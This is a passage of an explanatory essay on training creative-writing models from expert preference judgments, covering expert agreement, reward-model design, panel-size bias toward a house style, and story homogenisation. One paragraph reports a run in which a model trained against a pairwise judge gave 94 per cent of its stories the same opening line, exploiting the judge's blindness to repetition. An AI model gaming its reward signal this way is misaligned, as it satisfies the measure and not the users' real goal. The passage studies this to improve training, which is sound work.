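Developers can combine these options more easily if they know which judgments experts share. *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines this using 15,000 judgments by professionals in five creative fields. It covers design, not prose. The professionals tended to agree about technical correctness and visual hierarchy (how a layout guides the eye). They disagreed more about aesthetic direction and how much conceptual risk a design should take. The researchers argue that a model should be correct where professionals tend to agree and adjustable where they disagree more.

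Judgments of prose may divide in a similar way. Experts might agree that a metaphor is muddled or that the point of view slips, but disagree about whether ornate sentences are better than plain ones. Developers could then train every model to avoid the agreed faults and let users choose how ornate the prose should be. To learn which judgments experts share, developers would need several experts to judge each pair and give reasons, which multiplies the cost.

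Developers would also have to use the experts' disagreements correctly. Dropping the pairs on which experts disagree isn't enough, because a reward model scores every text, including kinds that weren't in its training data. If experts agree that overwritten passages are bad, a reward model trained only on the pairs they agree on might give all ornate passages low scores. Developers could instead keep the disputed pairs and train the reward model to give both texts in each pair about the same score.

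### A new house style

Training on a small panel of experts is likely to produce a new house style, even if the experts have excellent taste. Suppose experts in general are evenly divided between present-tense and past-tense stories, and each always chooses the tense they prefer. A panel of nine can't divide evenly. If it splits five to four, and the developers again set β to 0.1, a model that began by using both tenses equally will use the tense the majority prefers about 90 per cent of the time.

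A larger panel reduces this effect slowly. Among 28 experts, chance alone would produce a split of 16 to 12 or wider more than half the time, and a 16 to 12 split is enough to make the model use one tense 95 per cent of the time. With 516 experts, a typical accidental majority would still make the model use one tense about 64 per cent of the time. The same can happen with sentence length, humour and the way a story ends, so the model could acquire several habits that experts in general don't prefer. To reduce this effect, it is better to ask many experts for a few comparisons each than a few experts for many.

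A large panel doesn't on its own prevent a model's stories from becoming alike. Raychev and colleagues used judges derived from the votes of a large Reddit community, yet in one run 94 per cent of the trained model's stories had the same opening line at the point in training when the reference judge rated the model most highly. The judge compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise repetition across the whole set. An expert panel that worked in the same way would have the same limitation.

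Developers could reduce the problem by rewarding variety as well as quality, and by replacing some of the panel at each round of training. They could also have experts read 20 stories from the finished model in one sitting. Experts who had approved each story in a separate comparison might object when they saw the same opening line repeated across the set.
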